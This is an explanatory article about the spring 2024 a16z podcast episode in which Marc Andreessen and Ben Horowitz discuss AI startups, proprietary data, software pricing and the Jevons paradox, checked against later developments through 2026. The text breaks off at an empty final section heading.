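# The "State of AI" Episode of The Ben and Marc Show (2024)

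## The episode, its hosts and their interests

"The State of AI with Marc & Ben" is a podcast episode from the spring of 2024 in which the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz answer listeners' questions about artificial intelligence and building companies. They run Andreessen Horowitz, a firm in Menlo Park, California, also known as a16z. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, expecting many to fail and a few to grow enormous. For about seventy minutes, the hosts discuss whether a startup can survive alongside OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), what a company's private data is worth, how cheaper programming affects the cost of software, and whether the AI boom resembles the internet boom.

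Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, and Horowitz worked there with him during that earlier boom. Between 2006 and 2010 they invested $4 million in 45 startups, and in July 2009 they opened a16z. Horowitz (2024) recalls in *New Funds, New Era* that the firm started with two partners and a single $300 million fund. The conventional wisdom then was that each year produced only 15 companies that would ever reach $100 million in revenue, and that those 15 earned almost all of the industry's returns. By 2026 the firm was managing at least $90 billion.

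### One conversation, two titles

The hosts recorded the conversation for their own podcast, which a16z publishes. According to the episode list in a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast*, they started in August 2023 with communism and the film *Oppenheimer*, then moved on to Hollywood, universities, cryptocurrency and presidential politics. The AI conversation came out on 9 May 2024 as a16z's *Build Your Startup With AI* (2024). On 14 June, the firm reran it on its main podcast with a new introduction, as a16z's *The State of AI with Marc & Ben* (2024). The phrase "State of AI" had already appeared in quotation marks in the May blurb.

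The episode was recorded before either date. Andreessen promises to cover AI "as it exists right now in April of 2024", and later mentions that Microsoft released a small language model "yesterday". The automatic transcript on Podchaser, a podcast directory, gives the model's name as "five", but he plainly means Phi. According to Axios' *Microsoft releases open-source small language model* (2024), Phi-3 came out on Tuesday 23 April. The hosts therefore almost certainly recorded the episode on Wednesday 24 April, fifteen days before it was first released.

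Podchaser's transcript has no speaker labels. Andreessen reads out the questions and keeps addressing Horowitz by name, though, which settles most of the attributions.

### Eight questions and no interviewer

Andreessen had asked for questions on X, formerly Twitter. The hosts took eight and sorted them into four topics.

| Topic | What listeners wanted to know | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with large AI companies | What founders should build now; how small startups can compete with rivals that have far more computing power and data; which products built on OpenAI's models will gain from better models and which will die | 24 minutes |
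| Investment and the cost of startups | Why investors pour money into AI startups that will not be profitable soon; how technology investing changes if AI makes startups cheap to build | 12 minutes |
| Proprietary data | Whether data that rivals cannot get is the best defence once AI makes apps easy to copy; how companies should protect secrets and privacy | 15 minutes |
| Parallels with the early web | What AI today has in common with "web 1.0" | 20 minutes |

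The hosts bring up regulation in their answers, although nobody asked about it. They first mention it when they complain that large AI companies will not reveal their training data, then discuss it much longer and more heatedly when they compare AI with the early internet. They name no AI bill, and the only statute they name is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which comes up because of what health insurers may do with genetic data. In the June version, a clip of the angriest passage runs before the first question, so the audience hears about regulation early.

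There is no outside interviewer. The hosts pick the questions, and only the other co-founder of the same firm can object to an answer. They do disagree: Andreessen likes to open with what he calls a provocative statement and let Horowitz challenge it, and at one point he says that he will take the "more provocative and probably more bullish" side. Some of what Andreessen argues is therefore a position he has taken for the sake of debate, and quoting him out of context can make him sound surer than he is.

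At the end, Andreessen notes that they have got through only four questions (he is counting topics) and suggests a second part. *AI, Robotics & the Future of Manufacturing* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) followed on 16 May and takes up the leftover questions after a long digression about Boeing. The hosts seem to have recorded it in a separate session before Part 1 was released. In TranscriptBuddy's *Podcast transcript*, Andreessen opens with a joke about Boeing from "the most recent show we released", but Part 1 has no such joke.

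Part 2 focuses less on AI. The hosts ask why boards put accountants and lawyers in charge of companies that make aeroplanes, and Horowitz blames committees, which choose the candidate with no obvious weakness over the one with a great strength. He expects power to become the constraint once chips are plentiful, and guesses that with unlimited chips AI would use over a tenth of the world's power. The hosts then discuss companies that sell work done by AI instead of selling software, such as Hippocratic AI, an a16z investment that prices its AI nurse roughly as hospitals price a human one. Horowitz thinks useful robots are coming, though not within months, because current models do not represent physics well enough. Finally, Andreessen argues that the United States will get manufacturing back only by automating it as completely as possible.

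### The terms the hosts take for granted

An AI model of the kind discussed in the episode is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the code that uses them to turn a question into an answer. In training, a computer sets these numbers by working through a huge collection of text or images, predicting parts of it, and adjusting the numbers slightly each time to improve the next prediction. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, much of it from the internet, so that people can build many different products on it. The same model might be used in a legal assistant, a customer-service bot and a programming tool. The hosts call the few largest models "god models".

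Inference happens after training, when someone asks the finished model a question and it computes an answer. Andreessen explains in Part 2 that a service answering users cannot shut down for two weeks, but a training run can, because no user is waiting for it. Although training can last for months, a company can run it wherever power is available, pause it, and start again.

Training a model and running it also cost money in different ways. Suppose training costs T and each answer costs c in chips and electricity. After N answers the company has spent T + cN, or c + T/N per answer. If training cost $100 million, for example, T/N would be ten cents over a billion answers and one cent over ten billion. So a company that trains its own model needs a great many customers, while a startup that runs a model somebody else trained can ignore T.

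Whether it can do that cheaply depends on what the developer does with the weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4, its best-known model in 2024, on its own servers and charges for answers. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Phi-3 is an example. Its smallest version has 3.8 billion parameters (Axios conflates this figure with the amount of training data). According to Microsoft's *Introducing Phi-3*, this version is available through two public sites as well as Microsoft's own cloud, and can run even on a laptop. Microsoft concedes that the Phi-3 models do worse on tests of factual knowledge because their small size leaves less room to store facts. Sébastien Bubeck, a vice-president at Microsoft, told Axios that he would still use the best large model for a high-stakes purpose such as health care.

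The hosts usually say "open source" when they mean open weights. The term comes from ordinary software, where it means that anyone may read, change and reuse the code. Someone who has a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but cannot see its training data or rebuild it from scratch.

### What the hosts own

The hosts declare some of their interests on air. While discussing costs, Horowitz mentions that a16z is an investor in OpenAI, but he does not give the size of the stake. He introduces a company that makes software for debt collectors as one "in our portfolio". Podchaser gives the name as "Crest AI", which is presumably Cresta, whose *A letter from our founders* lists a16z among the investors in a $50 million round. Andreessen adds that the firm has backed makers of AI security cameras. Horowitz also says that a16z has just raised $7.2 billion, which he had announced eight days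 before the recording. This included $3.75 billion for larger and later investments ("growth"), $1.25 billion for infrastructure, $1 billion for apps, and $600 million each for games and for "American Dynamism", the firm's name for defence, space and manufacturing. He says that a16z is working to prevent the sort of regulation he objects to.

For the rest, listeners hear a general notice before the first question that a16z may hold investments in the companies discussed. Listeners have to look up which ones themselves.

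In his first answer, Horowitz argues that there is still room for startups beside OpenAI. He names four companies as examples, three of which his firm had invested in: Midjourney and Ideogram, which generate images; Databricks, which manages data for businesses; and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices.

- Databricks: a16z first invested in 2013, with $14 million.
- ElevenLabs: Li, Kim and Moore (2023), in *Investing in ElevenLabs*, announced that a16z was co-leading an early round and joining the board. Confino (2024), in *Another AI unicorn?*, reported that the firm then led an $80 million round that valued the company at $1.1 billion.
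- Ideogram: a16z's *Investing in Ideogram* dates the firm's involvement to the very first round. The next one, which a16z led, was also for $80 million, and Bloomberg Law's *Startup Ideogram Raises $80 Million for AI Image Generation* (2024) appeared exactly eight weeks before the recording.

The same is true of the open models that the hosts praise most, Mistral's and Llama. a16z led the French company Mistral's €385 million funding round in December 2023, according to *Shaping the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2023) by Orrick, the law firm that advised Mistral. The first sentence of a16z's *Investing in Mistral* is "AI should be open", and Anjney Midha, an a16z partner, serves on Mistral's board. Llama belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Part 1 only hints at this, when Horowitz tells him that Meta is "a company that you're familiar with". The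 episode also mentions Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, as an example of a business with useful private data. Coinbase and Facebook are both on a16z's own list of successes, *Builders We've Backed*, and Andreessen had been a director of Coinbase since 2020.

The hosts may still be right. Investors tend to buy shares in the kinds of company they believe will do well, so the holdings may simply follow from the opinions. But the holdings are a reason to give the hosts' word less weight. The hosts reason the same way about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had advised founders to assume that the big models will get a hundred times better. They point out that Altman would say this whether or not it was true, because it frightens off competitors. The hosts, who have $7.2 billion to invest, would likewise tell founders that startups can compete with Google whether or not it was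 true, so the case for their claim rests on the reasons they give.

Some of the hosts' remarks go against their interests and so deserve a little more trust. Horowitz, for instance, predicts "huge investor losses" in AI even though he has just raised a fund. The firm's investments also give it conflicting interests. It owns part of OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, and part of Mistral, which became known for giving models away. But when the hosts denounce the companies that want government to shut down open AI models, they name only Google and Microsoft. They may have had good reasons for leaving out OpenAI, but they do not give any.

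## Can startups compete with the largest AI companies?

Andreessen answers the first group of questions with the advice about hundredfold improvement that he credits to Sam Altman. Founders should ask whether such an improvement would be good news for their startup or a disaster. Andreessen does not remember where Altman said this. He had probably heard it on the investor Harry Stebbings's podcast, in 20VC's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap on the Future of Foundation Models* (2024), which came out on 15 April, nine days before Andreessen and Horowitz recorded their own episode. The transcript, 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, attributes the test to Lightcap, who was OpenAI's chief operating officer. Some of its speaker labels are wrong, but this one is plausible because the speaker goes on to describe what OpenAI's customers ask for.

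Altman makes the same point more bluntly. He says startups can either assume that models won't improve and build small products to make up for their current weaknesses, or assume that models will keep improving. OpenAI will "steamroll" the startups that bet on no improvement, he says, just by doing its job. Lightcap adds that companies that pass the test are easy to spot because they keep asking when the next model is coming out. That morning, the makers of an AI medical adviser had told Altman where the model fell short and which businesses they could open if it improved.

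"A hundred times better" is vague, and Horowitz asks in what way the models would be better. If a model gets one answer in ten wrong, a hundredfold improvement could mean getting one in a thousand wrong, and he is sure that models will improve that much in knowledge and accuracy. Nobody has a comparable scale for intelligence. The test is useful for making founders take improvement seriously, but not for forecasting how much models will improve.

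### Where Horowitz sees room

Horowitz broadly accepts the test but doesn't think it should stop startups from building foundation models. Many startups that build them are doing well, he says, because models differ in speed and strengths as well as intelligence. Midjourney and Ideogram produce very different images from the same prompt. Databricks combines its own model with its customers' data, so the model has to follow each company's access rules and interpret its records correctly. A better GPT would not hurt that business much. ElevenLabs is protected because developers have already built its voices into their products.

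He does advise against a "full frontal assault" on companies with so much money. He says a startup that expects to match GPT-4 in two years should not bother, because OpenAI will have moved further ahead by then. That is sound advice for most founders, but there have been exceptions. Few founders can raise money as Elon Musk can, but in a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), an interview published in January, Andreessen says that Musk's xAI started from scratch and caught up with the leading developers in under twelve months.

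Distillation gives startups a cheaper way to compete. A startup sends many questions to the best model it can access, collects the answers, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. Training costs less because the small model does not have to learn everything from raw text, and each answer costs less to compute because the model has fewer parameters. Horowitz says that if Altman builds the smartest model in the world, a startup can then make a distilled version of it.

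He doesn't mention that the owner of the large model may object. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its answers to develop competing models. By November 2026 the conflict had grown, and *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) listed a crackdown on distillation alongside American chip controls as a threat to Chinese developers. A startup that distils a rival's model needs continued access to that model, and its own version will usually lag behind. The result may satisfy customers who want something cheap and good enough, but distillation is a poor way to overtake OpenAI.

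### The dispute over a human ceiling

How much founders should fear better models depends on how good the models can get. Horowitz suspects they can't become smarter than the smartest humans. A language model learns to predict how people describe a complicated world in their own concepts, which may not match how the world is. Such a model would know more than any person and make fewer things up, but it might never discover a new law of physics. Horowitz admits that hardly any humans can do that either, so the models would still be extremely useful.

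Andreessen thinks the ceiling may be even lower for a plain question, which would get an average answer because average people wrote most of the internet text that models are trained on. But the training data also includes experts' writing, and a better prompt can draw on it. A model writes code with fewer security holes when asked for *secure* code. It also writes better graphics code when asked to write it as John Carmack would, because Carmack is one of the best graphics programmers in the world.

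Horowitz agrees, and points out that the limit he raised still applies, because prompting can only bring out expertise that some human has already written down. To surpass the best humans, models would have to improve in ways that don't depend on the human record, and Andreessen lists eight or ten possible ways. Some are practical, such as more chips, better engineering and cleaner data. Meta had also got good results by training its newest Llama for longer on the same data. As evidence that models learn more than surface patterns, he mentions a network trained only on chess games that had formed an internal picture of the board.

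The most important item on his list turned out to be what he calls a self-improvement loop. He describes it as getting a model to solve problems step by step, then retraining it on the answers.

1. Give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass certain tests.
2. Have the model attempt each problem many times, writing out its reasoning, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
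3. Check the results and separate the attempts that succeeded from those that failed.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that reasoning like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely, then repeat with the improved model and harder problems.

Suppose a model solves a kind of problem only once in twenty tries. The chance of at least one success in fifty tries is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%, so the developer will nearly always have a correct solution to train on. Finding that solution requires the checking in step 3, which Andreessen leaves out. Without it, the model would also be trained on its own wrong answers. He comes close to describing this step a moment later, when he suggests that models may be better at validating code than at writing it and could use the stronger skill to improve the weaker one.

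He was right to be optimistic about the loop. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason in roughly this way. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese developer, described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* and reported that it raised a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, called reasoning one of three foundations of human-level AI and expected it to define 2025.

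By November 2026, models had passed Horowitz's ceiling in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but told the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's readers that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. No prompt could have led a model to these proofs in its training data, because no human had written them.

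Horowitz's argument may still hold outside mathematics. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a developer can run the retraining loop without gathering evidence from the world. Checking a proposed law of physics may require building an apparatus and waiting for the result. This matters to founders because models are likely to improve fastest at work that a computer can check easily, and programming is the obvious commercial example.

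### Wrappers, copilots and pilots

Most software founders do not want to train a foundation model. Andreessen imagines one who builds an elaborate system to make a language model write good marketing material, then finds six months later that a new model does it just as well from a simple prompt. Critics call such products wrappers. Andreessen replies that one could equally call most modern software a wrapper around a database, and a lot of that software turned out to be very valuable.

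Horowitz says application companies earn their money by knowing how a customer works, which has little to do with how intelligent the model is. In a law firm, writing a brief is one task that has to fit together with fifty others. To make a song, someone has to decide which AI writes the words and which writes the music, and then combine the results. Horowitz admits that a16z has struggled to appreciate such businesses. When shown software for plumbers, the partners would ask where the technology was.

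This is a good answer to people who think that every wrapper is worthless, but the comparison with databases is limited. A better language model may well start writing the marketing material itself, which a faster database will never do. That is why founders need the 100-times test.

Horowitz also said in April 2024 that there were no AI pilots, "only AI co-pilots". Nobody could trust a model to write a correct program, or a court brief without invented citations, so a human had to check everything. Many application companies were trying to remove that need by adding software that tested the model's answers. He did not know whether they would succeed or whether the models would improve enough to make the added software unnecessary.

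OpenAI (2026) estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October 2026, two and a half years after the episode, its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI's own staff chose which tasks to give the agents, so the figures may overstate what the agents can do.

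An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using. If a three-hour task takes twenty minutes to check, and a person has to do the whole task themselves whenever the agent fails, they spend just under two hours on average at a 46% success rate. At 23%, the average is about two hours and forty minutes, which is hardly worth the trouble. If checking took as long as the work, the agent would save no time at either rate. Application companies can therefore still make money by making AI's work easier to check, although the model developers are trying to do the same.

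### Charging for what the software is worth

Andreessen advises founders to base a product's price on what it is worth to the customer, whereas engineers tend to add a markup to what it costs them. If software is worth $1 million a year to a company and the vendor charges 10% of that, the price is $100,000 and the customer is $900,000 better off. The price stays the same whether the software costs $5,000 or $50,000 a year to run, though the vendor keeps $95,000 in the first case and $50,000 in the second.

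Horowitz gives the example of debt collection, where Cresta's software lets fewer people collect more money. That is worth far more to a collection agency than an OpenAI subscription, which will not collect debts by itself. His own test is whether a startup can charge for the value it provides, or only for the work it would take a customer to build its own wrapper.

His question also shows a limit of Andreessen's calculation. If the customer could build an adequate substitute for $30,000 a year, or buy one from a competitor at that price, it would not pay $100,000, even though the software is still worth $1 million to it. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that he expects competition to push the price of agents down to the cost of computing, even in law and medicine, because anyone with enough chips can run another copy. A vendor can keep charging according to the software's value only if something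 stops rivals from offering the same thing, and private data is one commonly suggested barrier.

Andreessen was still recommending value pricing in January 2026. By then, some startups were trying to charge a share of what a programmer, doctor or lawyer would have cost. He argued that high prices are often good for customers because the vendor can spend more on improving the product. That is true if the vendor spends the money that way, but a vendor with no serious competitor doesn't have to. Model developers can also charge for value. In a discussion published by SaaStr, one speaker predicted that they would increasingly price tokens, the units of text they bill by, according to their value. Application companies would then have to pay more for their main input.

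### Who keeps the profit

Horowitz finally theorizes that if the best models are all about equally good, an application company can plug in whichever is best at the time. In his view, model developers will then fight a "death battle" in which the cheapest model wins, and the profit will go to tools and orchestration, the software that gives each part of a job to a suitable model and combines the results. Altman partly agreed, having told 20VC that the base model would not set companies apart in the long run and that knowledge of the individual user would matter more.

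In the January interview, Andreessen cites Cursor, an AI code editor whose maker a16z had backed, as evidence against the criticism that AI startups are just wrappers around other companies' models. He says companies like Cursor start with one purchased model but end up using a dozen, and may later use fifty or a hundred. He adds that they also build their own models, because they understand their field best, and can switch to an open-weight model if they dislike a supplier's prices.

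Cursor's position was less comfortable than this suggests. Bao (2026), in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites an employee who said Cursor had once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's executives had assured Cursor that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was mostly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code was earning money at a rate of $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor. On 5 January, two days before a16z published the interview, Cursor's chief executive had called an urgent meeting to tell staff they had to build their own models.

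They did so, starting from Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model, which is the kind of switch Andreessen and Horowitz had in mind. Cursor's revenue also kept growing, to a reported $2.7 billion a year, about fourteen times the figure a year earlier. But for a long time Cursor spent more on serving customers than they paid, so its gross margin was negative. In April 2026 Cursor gave Musk's SpaceX the right to buy it for $60 billion. If SpaceX declined, it would owe Cursor $10 billion and a supply of computing power. By November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, named only one model in its main menu, Musk's Grok.

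A commentator in TMTPost's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* concluded that Cursor had done most things right, and had even repaired its margins, but still could not escape the model makers. Cursor is only one company, though, in the field where models improve fastest, and others were growing quickly. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth*, report that Lovable, which lets people build software by describing it, grew from $100 million in annual recurring revenue in July 2025 to over $400 million in March 2026, when it had only 146 employees. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* found revenue surging at several application companies despite competition from Anthropic and OpenAI, though, as its title indicates, fast growth did not mean that they took in more cash than they spent.

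The model developers' revenue was much larger. Anthropic's rose from $400 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*) and reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its profits were less steady. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated an adjusted operating margin of 10% for the first half of 2026, excluding share-based pay and some other charges. In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to expensive computing power rented at short notice.

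A fair comparison with Cursor would require Anthropic's gross margin. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated it at about 44% for the second quarter, before Anthropic had published its accounts. Sacra gives firmer figures for the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure. But some of that spending was not for serving customers, so the gross margin could be well above the remaining 42%.

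So far, Horowitz is right that tools can grow into large businesses and wrong that the cheapest model wins. Anthropic grew about as fast as any company ever has, though its models were not the cheapest (PitchBook, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price*, 2026). A low price may not show that a developer is efficient. PitchBook points out that a price cut reduces a developer's margin unless it has better hardware or keeps its machines busier. Horowitz also did not consider that a model developer might build the tools itself, or that suppliers of computing power would take a large share of the revenue. They collected more than half of Anthropic's in the third quarter.

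Andreessen no longer claims to know who will win. He told a16z's interviewer that whether large models beat small ones, and whether startups beat established companies, are "trillion dollar questions, not answers". A startup has to pick one strategy and may fail if it picks wrongly, whereas his firm can invest in all of them, including ones that contradict each other.

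## Data, software costs and the investment boom

One listener suggests that once AI makes apps cheap to copy, proprietary data must be a company's best protection against rivals. Andreessen says this belief is nearly always "cope", internet slang for a story people tell themselves to feel better.

### What private data is worth

He argues that the internet holds perhaps a million times as much data as any one company, so a hospital chain's records add very little to what a model has already learned about medicine. He also argues that if data were so valuable, people would trade it at a market price. In Podchaser's transcript, the only traders he names are data brokers, which sell information about internet users and have stayed small.

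Horowitz partly agrees. He says that almost no company has data it could sell, but that every company has data that could improve its own business. While raising its $7.2 billion, a16z loaded its track record into an AI system so that investors could question it even at three in the morning. Coinbase must have seen every kind of attempt to break into a cryptocurrency exchange, and its records should help it stop future attempts, though Horowitz doubts that it could sell them. He makes an exception for source code, which software companies might consider their most valuable data. He knows of no software company that trains a programming model on its own code, which he attributes to the amount of code that is already public.

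The hosts then argue about an insurer with records on ten million people. Andreessen points out that governments and academics publish death rates for far larger populations, and asks whether the insurer's customers die any differently. Horowitz answers that the insurer took blood tests and asked about smoking before it sold the policies, so it has earlier health information that public tables lack.

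Horowitz has the better of this exchange. Suppose that in some age group 1% of non-smokers and 3% of smokers die each year, and one person in ten smokes. A table that leaves out smoking gives 1.2% for everybody, however many millions of people it covers. An insurer that bases its prices on 1.2% will lose its non-smokers to a rival that can identify them and charge them less. More data of the same kind would only make the 1.2% more precise. (In reality, plenty of research on smoking is public. Detailed blood tests linked to later deaths are much scarcer.)

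The missing market for data is also weaker evidence than Andreessen thinks, because data can be worth a lot to its owner and still be hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge a data set without seeing it, and once they have seen it they may no longer need to pay for it, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can also copy the data and pass it on, and privacy law rules out some sales. Coinbase has a further reason not to sell its security records, since the people who would pay most for them are rival exchanges and thieves.

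Andreessen doesn't stick to his position, either. In explaining why models will improve, he says some leading AI companies are paying to generate new data. In Part 2, according to TranscriptBuddy, he credits Tesla's progress in self-driving to about a million cars that send the company video nobody can download from the internet. His two positions are compatible if what matters is whether the internet offers a substitute. It does for general medical knowledge and ordinary code, but not for Tesla's video or an insurer's blood tests.

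Companies were already paying large sums for some training data when the hosts spoke. In February 2024 the discussion site Reddit told prospective shareholders that it had signed licensing contracts worth $203 million, mostly for text that anyone can read on its site. Made-to-order data was a bigger business. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which pays people to write and grade training material, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024, while its rival Scale AI had $870 million. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025. That October Mercor, another supplier, said it was paying doctors, lawyers and other experts a total of more than $1.5 million a day.

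AI companies spend far more on chips than on data, but the data market is not negligible, contrary to Andreessen's description. However, none of these deals paid a hospital or a bank for records it already had, so they are consistent with Horowitz's view that few companies own data they could sell.

Horowitz worries that the data a company feeds into a big model may end up helping its competitors, and he advises companies not to take that risk with data their competitiveness depends on. He also thinks it very likely that large AI companies have trained on data they had no right to use. That suspicion gained support in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Business customers have more protection than those authors did, because the main developers generally promise in their contracts not to train on customers'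 data, but customers have to trust them to keep that promise.

### Cheaper programming and the Jevons paradox

Andreessen pairs two listener questions. One asks why investors put so much money into AI startups that will not be profitable soon, and the other asks what happens to investors if AI makes startups cheap to build. Andreessen says the makers of foundation models are raising billions, while an AI version of Salesforce, the sales software company, might cost a tenth or even a thousandth of what the original cost.

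Horowitz says a16z has invested in both kinds. Some of its AI companies became profitable faster than perhaps any others in the firm's history, because their revenue grew faster than their costs. Even OpenAI has few employees for its revenue, and most of its enormous expenses come from creating models.

The difference between the two kinds has since grown. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Lovable, by contrast, has grown quickly with a tiny staff. But a small staff does not guarantee a profit when a company has to buy its answers from model developers, as Cursor did.

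Andreessen then argues that the savings from cheaper programming are illusory. He reads out Wikipedia's definition of the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. (In Andreessen's retelling, the price of coal falls and people buy more of it, which is not a paradox.) Likewise, if programmers can write software with less effort, customers may want so much more of it that the industry spends more on programming than before.

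Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. Suppose that the quantity of software people buy is Q = A × p<sup>−e</sup>, where p is the price and A is a constant. Total spending is price times quantity, or A × p<sup>1−e</sup>, so it rises as the price falls only if e is greater than 1. A tenfold price cut has these effects:

| Elasticity (e) | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
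| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 of the old level |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times the old level |

Andreessen calls demand for software "perfectly elastic, possibly to infinity". He seems to mean that people will always think of more software to want, although the term literally means that a seller who raised the price by a cent would lose every customer. The hosts give playful examples. A travel assistant could have Swiss chocolate waiting in a Paris hotel room, or arrange dinner with interesting guests in Boston. A security camera could detect that Horowitz is carrying a gun and match this to his habit of hunting on Thursdays. Horowitz also wants a full medical check every morning.

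These are good reasons to expect people to buy more software, but endless wants do not guarantee that they will spend more on it. At a price elasticity of 0.5, they buy three times as much and still spend two-thirds less.

Higher total spending would not by itself make it more expensive to found a company, either. If the industry spends 3.2 times as much, there could be 32 times as many companies, each costing a tenth as much to build, or the same number, each costing 3.2 times as much. The Jevons paradox does not determine which. Andreessen's best evidence on this point comes from Hollywood, where computer-generated effects should have made films cheaper, but audiences came to expect more of them, and studios competing for the same audience had to match one another. If software startups compete in the same way, founders may have to put the money they save into a better product, but this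 is an argument about competition and would need its own evidence.

### What buyers of AI have done

The closest measurements are for tokens, the units by which model developers bill. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They looked at open-weight models that several companies sell at different prices, and tracked how each company's sales responded when its price changed. They used this method because the best models are both expensive and popular, which makes a simple comparison of prices and quantities misleading. Their preferred estimate of the price elasticity was 1.11.

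This implies that a tenfold price cut would raise spending by 29%, which appears to narrowly support Andreessen. But much of the response comes from customers switching to a cheaper seller of the same model. That switching doesn't happen when all sellers cut their prices together, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. OpenRouter's software also steers some requests towards cheaper sellers, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against a short-run Jevons effect. They don't rule out a long-run effect, because a company may take a year or more to work out how to use cheaper AI.

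*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic. It found something like a Jevons effect only among very cheap, fast models, which customers built into so many products that total use rose sharply. Anjney Midha of a16z, who had no obvious reason to weaken Andreessen's case, co-wrote the study.

Prices have fallen far enough to test the theory. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years. The pace depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another.

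Customers have not kept these savings, a pattern that looks much like Andreessen's Hollywood example. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat because they kept moving to better models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) likewise found that prices halved about every 13 months for the cheapest class of models but showed almost no steady decline for the best ones, largely because models that reason at length cost so much more.

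Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that businesses' annual spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Andreessen would have predicted this growth, but it does not show that low prices were the cause, because the models were also improving and many companies were buying them for the first time. Finished software also takes more than tokens, since people have to decide what to build, check it and sell it.

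### Programmers and unemployment

If the Jevons argument held for programming, programmers would have little to fear from AI. In Part 2, Horowitz goes further and calls the fear that machines will take people's jobs the "most overblown" ever. He dates the AI revolution to 2018 and thinks unemployment "has gone nowhere but down since then".

The official American unemployment rate was about 4% in early 2018 and almost 15% in April 2020, when the pandemic shut much of the economy. It then fell to 3.4% in early 2023 and rose to 3.8% by March 2024. Horowitz would have been accurate if he had said only that unemployment was low and close to its 2018 level. Even that would be little evidence about AI, because few companies used it heavily before 2023 and the pandemic would have far outweighed its effects.

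His explanation is more useful than his statistic. He says you more or less have to start a new company to replace workers with AI, because existing ones find it hard to reorganise their work. That is a reason to expect job losses to come slowly, and he concedes that they "may happen yet". Andreessen adds that jobs for AI developers and consultants are growing far faster than AI could be replacing workers. But which effect is bigger also depends on how many people work in each occupation. An occupation of 100,000 people that grows by half adds 50,000 jobs, while one of ten million that shrinks by 1% loses 100,000.

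By July 2025, more demand for software had not produced more jobs for young programmers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers fared much better. Technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made them cut back, which may explain part of the fall. It probably does not explain all of it, because across occupations, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell even relative to that of colleagues at the same companies.

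### Overbuilding and the 2026 sell-off

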